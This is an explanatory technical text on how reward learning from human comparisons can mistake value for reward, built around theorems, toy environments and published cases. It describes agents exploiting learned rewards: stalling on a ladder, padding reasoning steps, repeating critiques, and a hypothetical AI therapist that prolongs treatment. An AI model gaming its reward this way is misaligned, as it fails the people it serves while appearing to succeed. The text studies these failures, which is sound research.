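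### People who judge decisions

When people judge by cumulative advantage and their beliefs are correct, all three learners do reasonably well. A learner that assumes partial or bootstrapped returns learns the advantages themselves as rewards, which is harmless within one environment, apart from ties in average reward. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage looks for any reward function that produces the same advantages under the real transition probabilities. The person can compare each action with any policy, not just the best possible one, provided the learner knows which policy it is.

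False beliefs defeat all three learners. Consider again the row of seven cells with the treasure at the right end. The person believes that the row wraps around, but a robot that moves left from cell 1 really hits a wall and stays there. These are the advantages the person has in mind:

| Cell | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |
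| 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 |

A learner that takes these numbers as rewards gives the robot 0 for every push against the wall. From cell 2, the robot can walk left and push forever for a total of 0, or walk right to the treasure for a total of −3. It chooses the wall, where its true reward is −1 at every step. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage does no better. It takes the wall into account, so it looks for rewards that would make pushing against the wall the best decision in cell 1, and an agent with those rewards also pushes against the wall.

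This is the one row in which fitting a bootstrapped return also fails, and it matters because the players of the delivery game seemed to judge partly by regret. That habit alone does less damage than the table suggests. Suppose someone in a deterministic environment scores a clip by its total reward plus V(s_T) − cV(s₀), where c is a fixed number and V may be wrong. A learner that assumes bootstrapped returns can fit these scores exactly with the reward

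r(s, a) + c[V(s′) − V(s)]

and the value (1 − c)V for the final state. This is potential-based shaping, which can mislead an agent if actions later lead to different states.

Judged this way, a push against the wall gets its correct reward of −1, because s and s′ are both cell 1. The failure in the table arises only if the person judges the push by the result they believe it has and ignores the result shown in the clip.

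### People who look ahead

If people judge clips by bootstrapped return, a learner that assumes partial return has to treat the value they expect after a clip as reward earned within it. Suppose that in some state action a earns 0 and action a′ earns 0.5. A person compares two one-step clips, one where the agent takes a and ends in a state with value 1, and one where it takes a′ and ends in a state with value −1. The scores are 0 + 1 = 1 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the person chooses the clip with the lower-reward action about 82% of the time. From these choices alone, the learner infers that a earns 1.5 more than a′, when it earns 0.5 less.

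The result depends on which pairs the person sees. If both actions lead to both final states equally often, the person chooses action a about 41% of the time overall. The learner then ranks the actions correctly but underestimates the difference between them as 0.36 instead of 0.5. If some pairs are like the misleading one and the rest share a final state, the learner gets the order wrong once more than about 28% of the pairs are misleading. More data won't correct these errors unless the mix of pairs changes. In real environments the mix is usually unbalanced, because people value an action largely for the states it tends to lead to.

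Marklund and Van Roy point out that the person's values can be entirely correct in this example. They add that if values differ enough between states, a suitable choice of pairs can make the learner rank the actions in any order.

A learner that assumes cumulative advantage is also unreliable here. Someone who gives every state the value 0 judges by total reward, so the example with the good and bad states applies. The alignment theorem's guarantee applies only to a learner that estimates r and V separately.

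### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines how much harm the mismatch between bootstrapped and partial return can do. It begins with an example in which an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is her *terminal goal*, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental goal*, something she wants for what it leads to.

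In a Markov decision process, reward expresses terminal goals. Value also includes whatever a state is expected to lead to. The paper considers rewards that depend only on the state, and writes V\* for the relative value of each state under the best policy. A learned reward function r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, for some c > 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*.

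The number β is the *degree* of conflation. At β = 1, the learner has entirely mistaken value for reward. The constants c and k allow for changes of scale and shift. The paper proves that β is unique unless r and V\* are the same up to scale and shift.

One might expect conflation to be fairly harmless, since it rewards an agent for reaching states that a sensible person would want it to reach. The paper's main example has three states that disprove this:

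- In the common state, which has reward 0, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt succeeds with probability ε.
- In the intermediate state, which has reward −1, the agent can stay or move on to the goal.
- The goal has reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/50. An agent that always moves on takes 50 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/52 = 19/52, or about 0.37, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying in the intermediate state forever.

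The proxy in the table is a faulty reward function that differs from the true one only in the intermediate state:

| | True reward | Relative value V\* (common state set to 0) | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Average if the agent always moves on | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Average if it stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 18.3 | 1 |

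Under the proxy, the agent averages 21/52 reward per step if it moves on to the goal and 1 if it stays in the intermediate state, so it stays and gets the worst possible true average reward. The goal's proxy reward is 20 times that of the intermediate state, but the agent can spend at most one step in 52 at the goal, while it can spend all its time in the intermediate state.

The proxy's degree of conflation is about 0.10. For these values of M and ε, the agent stops short of the goal once β exceeds about 0.072. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M when ε is small and M is large, so a rarer and more valuable goal makes the agent more sensitive to conflation.

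The paper's first theorem generalises the example. Suppose r̂ conflates reward and value to a degree of at least some fixed β\* > 0, whatever M and ε are. Then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the average of r̂ has a true average reward of −1. The proof shows that M > 9/β\*² and ε < β\*/3 are enough. For β\* = 0.1, these bounds are M > 900 and ε < 1/30, although the proxy already fails at M = 20.

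Any fixed degree of conflation leads to the worst possible outcome in some version of this environment, but in any given version, a small enough degree does no harm.

### How standard reward learning can return the value function

The second theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives conditions under which a learner completely conflates reward and value. People choose by the logistic formula with bootstrapped returns, but the learner fits a model that uses partial returns to unlimited data. People compare only single transitions that start in the same state. Any two states must also be linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears as the two end states of some comparison. Under these conditions, the learned reward r̂ equals the value function V plus a constant. This holds for any V, accurate or not.

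To see why, suppose two clips start in s₀, and one ends in s₁ and the other in s₁′. Both contain the reward r(s₀), so the person's choice depends only on V(s₁) − V(s₁′). The learner's scores for the clips are r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁′), which differ by r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). The fit is best when the predicted choice probabilities equal the real ones, so r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) must equal V(s₁) − V(s₁′). Following the chains from state to state extends this equality to every pair of states.

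The argument works only if the learner's sum includes the reward of the clip's last state. The paper's formula for the learner's score leaves that state out, while the proof includes it. Without the last state's reward, both clips would score r̂(s₀), the learner would predict 50% for every pair, and any reward function would fit equally well. The proof's convention is realistic because reward models for video clips often sum a score for every frame, including the last.

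The third theorem applies this result to the three-state environment, with a person whose values are V\*. If M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), every policy that maximises the average learned reward has an average true reward of −1. For ε = 1/50, M only has to exceed about 1.02. In the example with M = 20, the learned rewards are the values in the table, so the agent compares 18.3 for staying with 0.73 for moving on. The person in this theorem understands the environment perfectly and wants only the goal, so the error comes entirely from the learner's model of how she chooses.

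According to the paper, the learner should recover a mixture of reward and value from longer clips. The final state's value counts only once per clip, so its influence should shrink as rewards accumulate. But the three-state example fails at a conflation degree of 0.072, so reducing conflation may not be enough to prevent the failure.

### Stuck on a ladder

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives a historical example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The top rung is valuable because it is close to the key, and the agent can stay on it indefinitely.

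The agent comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Van Roy's lecture notes credit the case to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, but Ibarz and colleagues added this game later. They trained agents on nine games with expert demonstrations and comparisons of 1.7-second clips, scoring each clip by its partial return. New comparisons normally kept arriving while the agent learned, but in a separate test they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the predicted reward then rose while the true score collapsed.

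The ladder example shows what can happen when a reward model rewards a means to an end, but it is doubtful evidence that a person's foresight was the cause. Most comparisons in the study came from a program that chose clips by their true game score, without looking ahead. The labels behind the ladder were probably simulated too, because the frozen reward models came from the best of several runs and each experiment with human labels had only one run. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that a model trained on short clips learns only roughly when a reward arrives. Such a model may assign the key's reward to the moment before the agent reaches it, and so reward the agent for waiting on the ladder.

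Their results with human annotators are closer to what the theorems describe. The annotators were contractors told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced "reward pits", where agents got trapped in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Beamrider, however, human labels led to better play than simulated ones, probably because the annotators rewarded useful steps along the way.

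Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When people kept labelling, they could penalise a bad behaviour as soon as it became common. This remedy requires someone to notice each failure, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that complex environments have far too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

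### Evidence from recent reward models

There is little direct evidence of conflation in recent reward models. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described here report symptoms that resemble it, but none estimates the degree of conflation or tests whether people's expectations caused those symptoms.

The closest parallels involve language models that solve problems in several steps. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. If the score estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from that point on, it is a value. A training method that adds up these scores therefore treats value as reward, so an extra step that keeps success likely increases the total reward even if it brings the solution no closer to an answer.

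Several studies report behaviour of this kind. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up step scores made a model produce more steps of "thinking" and fewer steps towards a solution. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two kinds of process reward rose quickly during training, while the outputs became repetitive and less accurate. A third kind, which tied each step's reward to the final outcome, avoided this. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. But it also describes models that exploit rewards by using extremely few steps, which conflation doesn't explain.

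*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which designers chose the intermediate reward themselves. They trained a model to judge answers, and rewarded it both for correct verdicts and for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for verdicts fell. Good critiques were a means to good verdicts, so the reward arguably conflated means and end, but this came from its design and not from misreading choices.

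Many language models learn from comparisons of complete answers to the same prompt. If nothing after the answer matters, all three scores agree and this kind of conflation can't arise. The risk is greater when people judge unfinished work, such as part of an agent's long task.

The same applies when an answer has lasting effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who might repeatedly wash their hands or check locks. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts would probably reward the short exercises. Because a cured patient stops seeing the therapist and brings no further reward, the AI has a reason to repeat the short exercises indefinitely.

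### Rewarding progress without rewarding delay

Designers have good reasons to reward intermediate steps. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) explains that rewards for progress give a robot feedback before it finishes a task and help it work out which actions were useful. If the only reward comes at the end, a robot that never completes the task by chance gets no reward to learn from.

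The best policy can depend on whether the agent receives reward for being in a valuable state or for getting there. In the three-state environment, suppose we add the change in value, V\*(s′) − V\*(s), to the true reward at each step. Staying in the intermediate state doesn't change the value, so that policy still averages −1. An agent that always moves on gains value on the way to the goal and loses it all on the return to the common state. It still averages 0.37, so the right policy remains best.

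This is potential-based shaping without discounting. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses the discounted version for robots. It trains a model to predict how much of a task is complete, then adds β(γp′ − p) to the reward for each step, where p and p′ are the predictions before and after the step and β is a weight. If a robot drops what it was carrying and the predicted progress falls, it loses the reward it earned for picking the object up.

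Leaving out the discount factor γ breaks the exact guarantee, because the agent then receives an extra reward of (1 − γ) times its progress at every step. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) calls the result a "semantic trap", in which a robot stalls close to completion to keep collecting reward. But omitting γ can't cause this by itself. If the only reward is the change in progress, a robot that stops at 90% gets nothing more, so it does better to finish and collect the reward for the last 10%. Stalling is better only if finishing has some other disadvantage, such as being sent back to the start.

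Other designs limit how much reward an agent can collect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer runs or delayed endings. A bonus paid once per milestone can't build up this way, but it may still change which runs the agent prefers. *Tev* (2026) gives a successful run 1 + λ and a failed run at most λ, depending on how much of the task it completed, so every success ranks above every failure. The reward can still favour the less reliable of two agents. With λ = 0.25, this can happen only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. An agent that succeeds half the time and otherwise nearly finishes scores about 0.75 on average, while one that succeeds 59% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing scores about 0.74.

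The severe results also concern one small environment, where the agent can rarely visit the most rewarding state but can stay indefinitely in a state with high value and low reward. The paper argues informally that the same problem will occur wherever both conditions hold, but leaves a general theorem to future work. It also acknowledges that real reward models are unlikely to be the exact mixtures of reward and value that its definition requires.

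How large β must be to change the best policy depends on the environment. In the coffee machine example, brewing with a clean machine is the most rewarding step, and the careful policy does it four mornings out of five. Suppose a learner mixes the office's true rewards with the relative values, 0.96 for a clean machine and −3.84 for a clogged one, using the weights 1 − β and β. The careful policy then averages 1.8(1 − β), and descaling every morning averages −3(1 − β) + 0.96β. The careful policy remains best until β reaches 5/6, compared with 0.072 in the three-state example. Beyond that point, the agent descales every morning to keep the machine clean and never makes coffee.
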